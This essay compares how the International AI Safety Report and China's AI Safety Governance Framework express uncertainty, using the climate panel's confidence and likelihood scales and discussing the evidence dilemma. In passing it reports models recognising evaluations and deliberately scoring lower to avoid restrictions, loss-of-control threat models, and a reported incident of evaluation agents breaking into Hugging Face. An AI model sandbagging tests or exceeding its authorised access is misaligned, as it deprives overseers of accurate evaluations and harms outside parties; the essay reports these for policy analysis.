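# Uncertainty, confidence language and the evidence dilemma in Chinese and international AI risk documents

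## The documents compared and the words they use for uncertainty

Governments making policy on artificial intelligence (AI) have to deal with harms that may or may not happen, and often cannot use the available research to predict which will. Two series of documents, both begun in 2024, help them in different ways. The International AI Safety Report (the Report), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, and much of its text concerns how good the evidence is. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee known as TC260 has issued every September since 2024, is mainly a classified list of risks and measures against them.

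Both series cover crime committed with the help of AI. In the Report 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that people misuse AI systems to generate content for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery. They call the occurrence of these harms "well-documented", but add that "systematic data on their prevalence and severity remains limited".

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) has a corresponding entry on the use of AI in illegal and criminal activities. It says AI "can be used" in crime related to terrorism, violence, gambling and drugs, for example to teach criminal techniques or conceal illicit acts. Among the countermeasures for this group of risks, TC260 tells developers and providers to limit a service to what its users need and to remove features that people might abuse. The crimes on the two lists overlap only in part. The larger difference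 is that TC260 does not indicate how common such crime is or what the evidence for it is, while Bengio et al. recommend no action to providers in their sentence.

### Who writes the documents, for whom, and with what force

The Report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where the attending governments asked for a shared evidence base on advanced AI. An interim edition came out in 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat, and the British Crown owns the copyright. More than 30 people write the text under Bengio, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers of the 2026 edition. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to a group of senior researchers, to reviewers from industry and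 civil society, and to an Expert Advisory Panel whose members were nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

All of these reviewers advise, and none can veto the text. Bengio and colleagues state that the writing team had full discretion over the content, that the panel gave only technical feedback, and that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. They also make no specific policy recommendations, which probably explains part of the Report's style. The writers may not tell a ministry what to do about AI-enabled fraud, but they can tell it how far to trust the data. Policymakers, the intended readers, need that information to deal with what the Report calls the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting early on thin evidence and waiting for proof while exposed to harm.

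Chinese experts contributed to the Report, so it is not a purely Western document. China nominated a member of the advisory panel for the 2026 edition. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing, served as senior advisers, and the writing group included Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance research group with offices in Beijing and Singapore. Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, said in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". This is one well-placed person's judgement, given to a journalist, but it is consistent with the presence of Chinese scientists on both sides of this comparison. However, the advisory panel only gives technical feedback, so China's seat on it does not commit Beijing to any finding.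 The industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, but no company from mainland China.

The Frameworks are published by China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the CAC as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is also in the writing group of the Report 2026. TC260 published Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024, Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026, each time during the national cybersecurity week.

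China's national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT-CC, brought together AI institutions, research institutes and companies to draft Framework 2.0, according to the CAC announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements, along with leading laboratories and universities. The official notice for Framework 3.0, carried in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists a state academy for cyberspace research and the CAC's own data and technology centre among the drafters. Both the Framework and the Report series therefore rest on wide consultation of experts. However, the Report's writers decided the final text themselves, while the drafters in China worked under the guidance of the regulator that may later apply the Framework.

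No edition of the Framework is law. DataGuidance's *China*, an overview from a legal information service, states that Framework 1.0 is neither a mandatory law or regulation nor a national standard. The CAC called Framework 2.0 a "technical document" of TC260. When Framework 3.0 came out, Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) why companies should care about a text that does not bind them. He compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company's conduct. He added that companies that follow the guidance voluntarily should gain credit with consumers.

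The Framework's more important effect may come through standards. In January 2025, four months after Framework 1.0, TC260 issued a draft plan of technical standards to put it into practice. By the time Sheehan and Singer wrote in October 2025, standards from that plan on labelling AI-generated content had taken effect. Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for sorting and grading AI risks. Regulators of individual sectors are meant to adapt the grading system to their own fields. Sheehan and Singer compare the Framework with the AI Risk Management Framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023. Both are guidance without legal force, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its version into binding rules much faster.

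The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) is a national standard that has been in effect since November 2025. A summary issued with its English translation warns that the stricter measures may be hard to enforce in such a competitive industry.

The intended audience of the Frameworks is less obvious. Sheehan and Singer conclude that Framework 2.0 is mainly for domestic readers such as standards bodies, ministries and AI developers. They point to its release at a Chinese cybersecurity event, and not at the United Nations a week later, and to the domestic standards that had already followed from Framework 1.0. They reach this conclusion after weighing signs that could suggest a diplomatic document. The same signs appear in Framework 1.0, which TC260 presents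 as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and to build consensus among governments. SESEC, the European standardisation office in China, which reprinted TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), also notes that the committee supplied the English text itself. If Sheehan and Singer are right, the typical reader writes standards or runs a compliance department, and has more immediate use for a named risk with a measure attached than for an essay on the quality of the evidence.

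### Likelihood, severity and confidence

The two series also differ in scope. The Report covers general-purpose AI, which it defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves out subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright that the 2025 edition included. TC260 covers AI as a whole, including self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. Comparisons of how the two series handle uncertainty therefore work best on risks that both cover, such as crime, cyberattacks and weapons.

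A hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm, such as a model that can explain how to make a toxic agent. Risk combines a hazard with the likelihood and severity of the harm. According to Bengio and colleagues, the governments at Bletchley Park started the Report so that institutions could act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of each risk.

Severity is often easier to state than probability. In Framework 1.0, TC260 warns that AI can greatly reduce the capability non-experts need to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It is clear without a study that the harm could be enormous. The committee calls the risks to national security and public health "serious", but it does not estimate how likely a non-expert is to succeed.

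Bengio and colleagues do not give a probability at the corresponding point in their summary either. They report that several AI companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing before release "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The phrase describes the strength of evidence, meaning how much support the available tests, data and theory give to a claim. The tests were not strong enough to exclude the danger, but this does not show that the danger is likely.

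Confidence is a judgement of how far a finding can be trusted, given the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. It is easy to confuse with likelihood because everyday speech uses the same words for both ("I'm fairly sure it will rain"). A fair die has a one in six chance of landing on six, which is a low likelihood, but anyone who has inspected the die can have very high confidence in that figure.

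A high likelihood can also come with low confidence. Suppose a ministry asks whether AI-written fraud against pensioners will rise next year, and the only data are one bank's complaint records. An analyst might put the chance of a rise at 85%, because the tools are getting cheaper and the bank recorded more complaints last year. But the analyst should have low confidence in that estimate, since a second bank's records, or a change in how customers report fraud, could easily lower it to 50%. An official who hears only "likely" will think the matter more settled than it is, while one who hears only "the evidence is limited" may wrongly conclude that a rise is improbable.

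The same distinction applies within a single risk. It is practically certain that some criminals will use AI for fraud next year, and confidence in this is high because cases are on record. How much fraud they will commit is a separate question, on which the Report says systematic data are scarce.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese texts are also hard to compare with the English ones because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English writers on AI usually use "safety" for accidents and unintended behaviour, and "security" for protection against attackers and, in politics, protection of the state, so a translator has to choose between them each time. On the cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), *anquan* is translated as "Safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. The 2025 standard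 on generative AI has *anquan* twice in its title, and the English version translates it once as "Cybersecurity" and once as "Safety". *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, by the American law firm Haynes Boone, uses "Security" in the title of Framework 1.0.

The sentence that opens the principles of Framework 3.0 uses *anquan* five times: in a general "concept of *anquan*", in the statement that development and *anquan* deserve equal weight, in the *anquan* risks of AI, in the *anquan* responsibilities of the parties involved, and in the aim of *anquan* and reliable AI. Framework 1.0 has nearly the same wording, and TC260's own English version of it uses "security" in the first two places and "safety" or "safe" in the other three. The English therefore splits into two an idea that runs through the whole Chinese sentence.

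This affects what counts as a risk. TC260 lists among AI's inherent *anquan* risks both the tendency of models to invent facts and the danger that certain countries will use export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software. Few English-speaking engineers would call the loss of a chip supplier a safety risk, but the grouping is natural in Chinese. The grouping also affects what a likelihood could mean. Engineers can estimate how often a model invents facts by running it many times, but the chance that a foreign government will tighten its export controls depends on political decisions and can't be measured in a laboratory. It would therefore be harder to assign probabilities to a Chinese list of *anquan* risks than to a list of technical failures, even if everyone who drafted it favored doing so.

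### The climate panel's scales

The best-known method for stating uncertainty to governments comes from climate science. Hundreds of authors write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, and they could easily use the same word in different senses. To prevent this, the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field, Stocker and colleagues, 2010) sets out calibrated language, the specialists' term for uncertainty words whose meanings are fixed in advance. It has one scale for confidence and another for likelihood.

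A chapter team bases its confidence in a finding on two judgements. It rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rates the agreement as low, medium or high. It then combines these ratings to choose one of five confidence levels: very low, low, medium, high or very high. No formula sets the level, so different teams could assign different levels to the same combination, but confidence should rise with more evidence and more agreement. The level is a judgement in words, and the note warns against reading it as a probability.

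Likelihood is for findings where the authors can put a probability on an outcome, whether from statistics, from models or from expert judgement. Each term stands for a range:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

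The ranges deliberately overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". Authors are to use the more precise term when they can support it. They may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they do not know. They must also state their level of confidence next to a likelihood unless that confidence is high or very high, a rule that covers cases like the 85% estimate from one bank's records. Experiments have shown that many readers do not interpret the terms as intended, even when their meanings are fixed.

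The note also has instructions for weak evidence, which may be its most useful part for AI. Where scientists understand a process poorly or cannot measure it, authors should still report the evidence and the agreement, but nothing more. As knowledge improves, they can give the direction of a change, then its order of magnitude, then a range, and only after that a probability.

Under these rules, the Report would split its sentence on AI-enabled crime into two findings. The first, that criminals use AI for fraud and blackmail, could carry high confidence if experts agree, because cases are on record. For the second, how common such crime is, the Report would write "limited evidence", add the degree of agreement, and use no likelihood term. TC260's entry fits neither scale, because "can be used" does not rate evidence or agreement and is true at any probability above zero.

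## How the International AI Safety Report says how sure it is

The Report also uses the word "likely", but without a table of probabilities like the climate panel's. The opening pages, summary and eight sections on particular risks in the 2026 edition don't define the word, or the terms used to grade evidence. The Report describes the evidence on different questions as "robust", "strong", "mixed" or "limited", and readers have to work out from the context how far apart these grades are.

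The International AI Safety Report warns at the start of its chapter on risks that including a risk does not necessarily imply that it "is likely, severe, or requires policy action". Readers therefore can't infer how likely a risk is from its inclusion and have to look at the wording of each finding.

### Ranking the evidence

The International AI Safety Report most often indicates how sure it is through the adjectives it uses for evidence. Its introduction separates risks with robust empirical evidence, such as harms from AI-generated media, from risks that depend on future capabilities, where researchers have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The sections on each risk give more detail, which the summary and headline points shorten. The shorter version is sometimes more confident.

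For example, the summary of the International AI Safety Report describes the real-world use of AI for manipulation as "documented but not yet widespread". A few recorded cases are enough to support "documented", but "not yet widespread" requires some kind of count, and the report has only indirect evidence. AI companies that investigated influence operations on their own services found little sign that people widely shared the content, and only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classed as AI-generated. The body of the section is more careful, saying there is "limited systematic evidence" that such manipulation is widespread or effective. This describes the state of the research and leaves open whether manipulation is in fact widespread, which is important because manipulation works best on people who do not notice it.

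The laboratory evidence is much better. In one experiment with 76,977 participants, AI systems shifted people's agreement with statements on policy issues by about 12 percentage points. In another, on trivia questions, AI systems shifted beliefs by 17 points and human persuaders by 9. But the report also gives reasons why the effect may be weaker outside the laboratory: distributing the content costs money, people have more to lose from a wrong belief, and they hear competing views.

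The International AI Safety Report also words a finding about jobs more strongly when repeating it. It first says that two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, found "no discernible relationship" between AI and overall employment. Later in the section, and again in the summary, this becomes "no effect". But the studies could have missed an effect that was too small for the data to show, or the data could have measured the wrong thing. The report notes that most studies use "exposure", meaning that AI could do some of the tasks in a job, because there are few figures on who actually uses AI.

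A number can lose its context in the same way. According to the summary, an AI agent in one competition identified 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". The section on cyberattacks explains that the organisers had put these vulnerabilities into the software themselves. The agent also found some unplanned ones, but no one knows how many of those the software contained, so the share it found can't be calculated.

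These changes are small, and every summary loses detail. But the summary's wording matters more than the sections' because many officials will read only the summary. The table compares the two wordings for five risks.

| Risk | Wording in the summary | Wording in the section | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Attackers are "actively using" AI; whether attack or defence gains more "remains uncertain" | "Strong evidence" of use; effect on overall scale and severity "remains uncertain" | Threat reports, many by AI companies; competitions; benchmarks |
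| Biological weapons | Developers "could not exclude" that models might help novices | "Substantial uncertainty" about the added risk; evidence of practical help is "mixed" | Tests of knowledge; a few trials with harmless substitute tasks |
| Manipulation | "Documented but not yet widespread" | "Limited systematic evidence" that it is widespread or effective | Many persuasion experiments; companies' investigations |
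| Loss of control | Current systems "lack the capabilities" | "Early signs of relevant capabilities"; opinion on likelihood "varies greatly" | Laboratory tests; theory; expert opinion |
| Jobs | "No effect on overall employment", some decline for early-career workers | "No discernible relationship" in two national studies; economists disagree about the future | Employment data; studies of online freelance work |

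### Plain negatives

The line on loss of control is the bluntest in the table. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The International AI Safety Report bases its negative finding on several weaknesses in the systems it reviewed. AI agents lost track of long tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. The best of them completed only half of the software tasks that take a person just over two hours. Agents also could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, which a system would need to copy itself. A system would have to overcome all of these weaknesses at once, so the finding looks sound for the evidence the report considered, which ends in December 2025.

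The claim that AI systems "lack the capabilities" for dangerous tasks depends on tests, about which the report's writers have serious doubts. They report that models now often recognise when someone is evaluating them. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that a high score would trigger restrictions. The chapter on capabilities adds that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a dangerous task, which is the kind of claim "lack the capabilities" makes. The writers may well think the other evidence outweighs this problem, but readers cannot tell because the claim has no stated level of confidence.

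Negative findings also go out of date. On cyberattacks, the International AI Safety Report states that AI systems "cannot yet execute them autonomously", and then that fully autonomous attacks from start to finish "have not been reported". The second wording is safer because it covers only what people knew. In July 2026, five months after the Report came out, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as AFP reported in *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). The first statement may have been right about the systems of 2025, but "yet" gives a ministry no indication of how soon it might stop being right.

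### Disagreement among experts

Where experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report usually describes the competing views. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe the harm could be. The report attributes this disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Economists also disagree about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether enough new kinds of work will appear.

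This is more useful than just "low agreement" would be, because an official can see what kind of evidence would settle the matter. For example, a ministry worried about employment could watch whether new occupations are growing. But "some" and "others" are vague, and "some experts" could mean half the field or a dozen people. The wording also leaves unclear how far apart the groups are. Two researchers who put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and 10% may both think it deserves attention, while a third who calls it implausible may also have 1% in mind.

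### Evidence gaps

Every section on a risk also has a passage on evidence gaps. The best of these explain whether the evidence could overstate or understate the risk. In the section on cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues explain that a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, overstates a model's ability if the answers were in the model's training data, but understates the danger if the model fails at a step where a human attacker could easily have helped. Reports of real incidents show that attackers used AI, but rarely show whether the attack would have happened without it.

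The main gap in the evidence on biological weapons is how much AI would help people carry out an attack. Models do strikingly well on tests of knowledge, and one OpenAI model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. To measure the practical effect, researchers need uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI system with people who only have the internet. These studies are expensive, and having volunteers work on real weapons could break the law or an international treaty, so researchers use harmless substitutes such as growing low-risk bacteria. Earlier uplift studies found no effect or a small one, generally not statistically significant, but they had small samples and tested models that are now old. A more recent study found that AI helped substantially. The International AI Safety Report concludes that larger studies are needed and that it is unclear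 whether present evaluations overstate or understate the risk.

For loss of control, the International AI Safety Report lists a different kind of gap, a lack of detailed threat modelling (working out step by step how a harm could come about) and of estimates of the uncertainty itself. It also says it is difficult to determine when a model would be dangerous enough to justify mandatory measures.

These passages are more useful to an official deciding which study to fund than a label such as "medium confidence", but they do not rank the gaps. The report uses the same heading for missing data on AI use in Danish firms and missing knowledge of whether a terrorist could follow a chatbot's laboratory advice, and it does not show which gap, if filled, could overturn a finding.

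### Two findings in the climate panel's terms

Bengio and colleagues come closest to calibrated language in a table on trends in cyber threats. They write that AI is "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, because AI is clearly capable of the task and several sources report that multiple actors use it in real operations. For influence operations they write "likely" and give only the second reason. For the theft of data and passwords, they judge that AI's contribution appears limited. The terms follow the strength of the reasons, but the caption assigns no probabilities to them. The table also quotes an outside source's forecast that malign influence will "almost certainly increase", and readers cannot tell how that "almost certainly" compares with the writers' "very likely".

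On the climate panel's scale, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, and the finding on phishing could probably meet that standard. "AI contributed to the rise (very likely, high confidence)" is hard to dispute, partly because so many cases are on record and partly because the claim is so weak. It would be true whether AI caused 1% of the increase or 90%. A ministry deciding how much to spend would need a second finding, perhaps "AI caused most of the rise". For that, the report could give only "limited evidence" and a rating for agreement, which it does not currently include.

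The exercise would also expose a possible contradiction. At the start of the section, the International AI Safety Report says it "remains uncertain" whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks. Later, it says AI "is contributing to observed increases in attack speed and scale". One statement may refer to the total number of attacks and the other to the size of single attacks. The writers would have to clarify what they mean if they gave each finding its own confidence level.

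The finding on loss of control also needs to be split. One part would cover the systems that existed in December 2025: "These systems could not cause a loss of control (medium evidence, high agreement, high confidence)." These ratings are only a guess at what the writers would choose. Someone who gave more weight to the doubts about testing might choose "medium confidence" instead, and the report's present wording is compatible with either.

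The other finding would be about the future, and its wording is even less specific. The International AI Safety Report refers to the "likelihood of loss of control" without giving a time period, though a 5% chance by 2030 and a 5% chance by 2100 call for very different policies. The event is also loosely defined. Regaining control may be "extremely costly or impossible", which covers both disasters that humanity can repair and disasters it can't. The climate panel's rules would allow the description "limited evidence, low agreement" for this finding, but not a likelihood term.

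### From the interim report to the 2026 edition

Disagreement was prominent in the report from the beginning. Bengio (2024), *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the interim edition, described research on general-purpose AI as "not yet settled science". On risks such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, he and his 75 contributors wrote only that their likelihood "is debated among researchers". They attributed the debate to experts' different expectations of how fast AI would advance, what societies would do to limit the risks and how well those efforts would work. On the pace of progress, some experts considered a slowdown "by far most likely", and others thought extremely rapid progress possible or even likely. The interim edition had a separate part at the end called "Differing views", a heading that does not appear on the contents pages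 of the later editions.

The emphasis on evidence gaps came with the first full edition in January 2025. In his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) explained that the contributors had restructured the text to make it more relevant to policymakers, partly by highlighting these gaps. He also added a note on test results for OpenAI's new model o3, which the company shared after the writers finished on 5 December 2024 but before publication. The results included a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that, he wrote, "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently".

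In his note, Bengio asked readers to keep in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written. He added that there was no information to confirm or rule out major new risks from the new o3 model. The note in effect lowers confidence in the whole report. Bengio mentions cyber and biological attacks, jobs, energy use and loss of control as areas where o3 could matter, but he does not say which findings it affected most.

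Two shorter Key Updates followed in October and November 2025, the first on capabilities and their implications for risk, the second on technical safeguards and risk management. They updated the Report between yearly editions, which partly addressed the problem that o3 had exposed. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues kept the discussion of evidence gaps and added material on the future, drawing on research by two outside organisations. Bengio explains in the foreword that policymakers should understand the range of potential outcomes despite the uncertainty.

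### Forecasts with numbers, scenarios without

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, supplied the first set of figures. Its experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath by 2027, and 75% by 2030. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems by mathematicians. One of the leading models solved about 25% of it when the 2026 edition of the report was written. In the experts' median scenario, AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030.

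Bengio and colleagues also cite a pilot study on whether AI could speed up its own development. Forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert on AI forecasting put it at 20%. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of predictions, put it at 8%. The estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems outperform human researchers on projects lasting a month. This must be the superforecasters' estimate, since the experts' was already 20%.

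That last figure is perhaps the most useful, because it shows how much the superforecasters would change their estimate if a specific, observable event happened. An official who learns that AI has overtaken researchers on month-long projects knows that this group would roughly double its estimate.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) provided four scenarios for AI in 2030, each with a comparison from the history of technology:

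- **Progress stalls.** AI systems quickly do tasks that would take people hours, but they remain unreliable and need a lot of human support. The speed of passenger aircraft levelled off in this way after about 1960.
- **Progress slows.** The systems are useful assistants that can work with a computer and correct some of their own errors. The comparison is with antibiotics, where discoveries became rarer once researchers had made the easy ones.
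- **Progress continues.** The systems are like expert collaborators and complete many digital tasks that would take a person a month. The comparison is with Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years.
- **Progress accelerates.** The systems match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and can revise their own strategies. DNA sequencing improved at a similarly increasing rate between 2000 and 2020.

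Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and note that there is little expert consensus on which is most likely. They don't assign probabilities. This makes sense for a planning exercise, because a ministry can check whether its policies would cope with each scenario. But "plausible" is even vaguer than "likely". A ministry can reasonably give the fourth scenario to a small team if it has a 2% chance, but needs to review most of its long-term plans for education and employment if the chance is 30%.

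Unlike the scenarios, the forecasts can be checked. The one on mathematics already looks too cautious. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on a corrected version of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so it would probably do well on the undergraduate problems. One question is not enough to show that the experts are poor forecasters, especially as they had only given a 50% chance. Still, the next writing team can learn something from the miss that it could not have learned from a sentence like "experts expect progress to continue", which would have been true either way.

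### Should the Report publish probabilities of harm?

All of these figures are about capabilities, the pace of progress or electricity use, and none is the probability of a harm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have argued against publishing such probabilities, at least for the most extreme harm. Narayanan was a senior adviser to all three editions of the Report, and Kapoor was a writer of the last two. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) is about estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

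A forecaster can base a probability on how often similar events have happened, as a car insurer does, or calculate it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for an asteroid. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither method works for extinction by AI, because there are no similar events to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. That leaves forecasters with personal judgement, which looks like a measurement when it is given as a number. They think a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions helps little, because no one can test forecasting skill on events that are extremely rare or have never happened.

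Some evidence in the Report supports this. In the pilot study, the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts differed by a factor of two and a half, even though the question was only about the speed of progress over a few years. Bengio's remark about o3 shows that even the chair could misjudge what AI would be able to do within a few months. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI companies' safety frameworks typically have no explicit quantitative thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Engineers in those industries can draw on decades of recorded failures, but no such record exists for loss of control.

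The usual reply is that officials act on probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down. A minister who reads that some experts find loss of control implausible, and then spends nothing on preventing it, has treated the chance as very small. If the Report gave a range, people could at least argue about it. A minister can justify cheap measures such as incident reporting without a number, because they make sense across a wide range of estimates. This is harder for expensive measures, where the decision depends on how large the risk is.

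Numbers also make mistakes easier to catch. Bengio and colleagues write that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030. Some pages later, they write that it would be roughly 3,000 times greater by then if the recent trend of about fivefold growth per year continued. Fivefold annual growth gives a 125-fold increase after three years and a 3,125-fold increase after five, so the two figures probably assume different numbers of years. Readers could not have noticed this discrepancy if both passages had said "grow substantially".

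But a summary gave the 77% figure from the hacking competition without explaining that organisers had planted the vulnerabilities. A figure of, say, 5% for a catastrophe would spread much more widely, and journalists would probably drop the range and caveats within a day. This seems a stronger reason for caution than the claim that experts' judgements are worthless, because judgements can be informative without being precise.

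Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about extinction, and it is much weaker for harms that are already occurring, since police forces and banks count frauds and statistical offices count jobs. The climate panel's rules call for a probability only where the science supports one, which fits this difference quite well. For loss of control, the Report could leave out the percentage, as it does now, and state how much the experts disagree. For phishing or entry-level jobs, it could try to give a range for how much of the change is due to AI or, where the data don't allow that, say whether the effect is more likely to be large or small.

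## The evidence dilemma: acting before or after harm is proven

Officials have to decide whether to act on a risk while it is still uncertain. In the 2025 edition of the Report, Bengio traced this "evidence dilemma" to the speed and unpredictability of AI progress. Precautions based on limited evidence might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait for stronger evidence, society could be unprepared, or it could be too late to reduce the risk at all.

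Bengio and colleagues kept the dilemma in 2026 but changed how they describe both sides. They now write that early measures can be "ineffective or even harmful" and that governments can entrench them. They also write that waiting can leave society vulnerable, but they no longer warn that mitigation could become impossible. An unnecessary measure wastes money, but an entrenched bad one also makes it harder to adopt a better one, so the new wording puts more weight on the danger of acting too early, though the change may be only editorial.

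The 2026 edition also explains the dilemma more fully. It attributes the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to AI companies knowing things about their systems that outsiders don't, such as what problems came up in development and how the models did on internal tests. The second cause matters for policy because governments can require companies to disclose what they know, even though they can do little about the difficulty of the science.

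### Testing the premises

The argument behind the dilemma has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI capabilities change faster than researchers can gather evidence of harm.
2. Governments that act early can entrench bad measures.
3. Governments that act late leave society exposed in the meantime.
4. Therefore neither acting nor waiting is safe by default.

Bengio illustrated how fast a risk can grow with the example of students cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. This is good evidence that risks can emerge suddenly, but weaker evidence that researchers can't keep up, since teachers presumably noticed the essays almost as soon as students handed them in. The claim that researchers can't keep up fits biological weapons better, because a realistic experiment takes months and nobody wants to wait for data from real attacks. Fraud is somewhere in between,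 because banks and police keep records, though incomplete ones. The delay in the evidence therefore has to be judged separately for each risk.

Governments have already adopted some early measures that may not last. Some rules base a developer's obligations on how much computing power was used to train its model. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, so a threshold based on training may miss some capable systems. Bengio and colleagues note that major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Amending a threshold set in statute could also be slow, while a regulator can usually revise guidance much faster. How entrenched a bad measure becomes therefore depends on its legal form.

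Waiting can also entrench early technical decisions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of the early internet, where such decisions persisted even as risks emerged. While a government waits for evidence about AI, companies and customers build their work around the systems they have. The danger of entrenchment is therefore a reason for care both in acting early and in waiting.

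Exposure matters much more when people cannot repair the damage. A school can change its exams after a bad year, but a developer that publishes a model's weights, the files anyone needs to run it, cannot recall them if the model later proves dangerous. A clean record is also poor evidence about rare disasters. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Those successes were one reason engineers neglected safety warnings before the tenth launch.

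The conclusion applies much more to some measures than to others. If a government requires companies to report serious incidents and few occur, the companies lose only a little time on paperwork. Banning a useful type of model would do far more damage if the ban proved unnecessary. The dilemma is worst when protection requires large sacrifices and the harm is irreversible. Even then, a ministry that accepts that both choices are risky still has to work out which is riskier.

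### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The evidence dilemma resembles an older problem in technology policy. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a society can easily change a technology while it is new, but can't yet foresee its harmful effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much of the economy relies on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

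In Collingridge's dilemma, society loses control over the technology by waiting, whereas in the Report's dilemma, it suffers whatever harm occurs in the meantime, even if control is as easy as before. Suppose a bank is considering whether to telephone customers before large transfers, in case a fraudster has cloned a relative's voice. The bank can introduce these calls as easily next year as this year, so it loses no control by waiting, but some of its customers may lose their savings. Conversely, a hospital that has rebuilt its records around one company's model may have plenty of evidence of the model's faults and still be unable to replace it.

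Collingridge also expected knowledge to improve as a technology spread. This is less certain for AI, because companies may replace a model before researchers have finished studying it. The best evidence may then be about an older model than the one the ministry is asking about.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how much the timing of evidence matters. Suppose a ministry is deciding whether to buy protection against an AI-enabled attack. The risk is real with probability *p*, and if it is real, an unprotected country would lose *L*. Protection costs *C*. If the ministry waits, decisive evidence arrives in time with probability *q*, in which case the ministry buys the protection.

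Acting now costs *C*, whether or not the risk is real. Waiting costs nothing if the risk isn't real. If it is, the ministry pays *C* when the evidence comes in time and suffers *L* when it doesn't. The expected cost of waiting is therefore:

*p* × (*qC* + (1 − *q*)*L*)

Let *p* be 5%, *L* 1,000 and *C* 20, in any unit of money. If *q* is 90%, waiting costs 5% × (18 + 100), or 5.9. If *q* is 50%, it costs 5% × (10 + 500), or 25.5.

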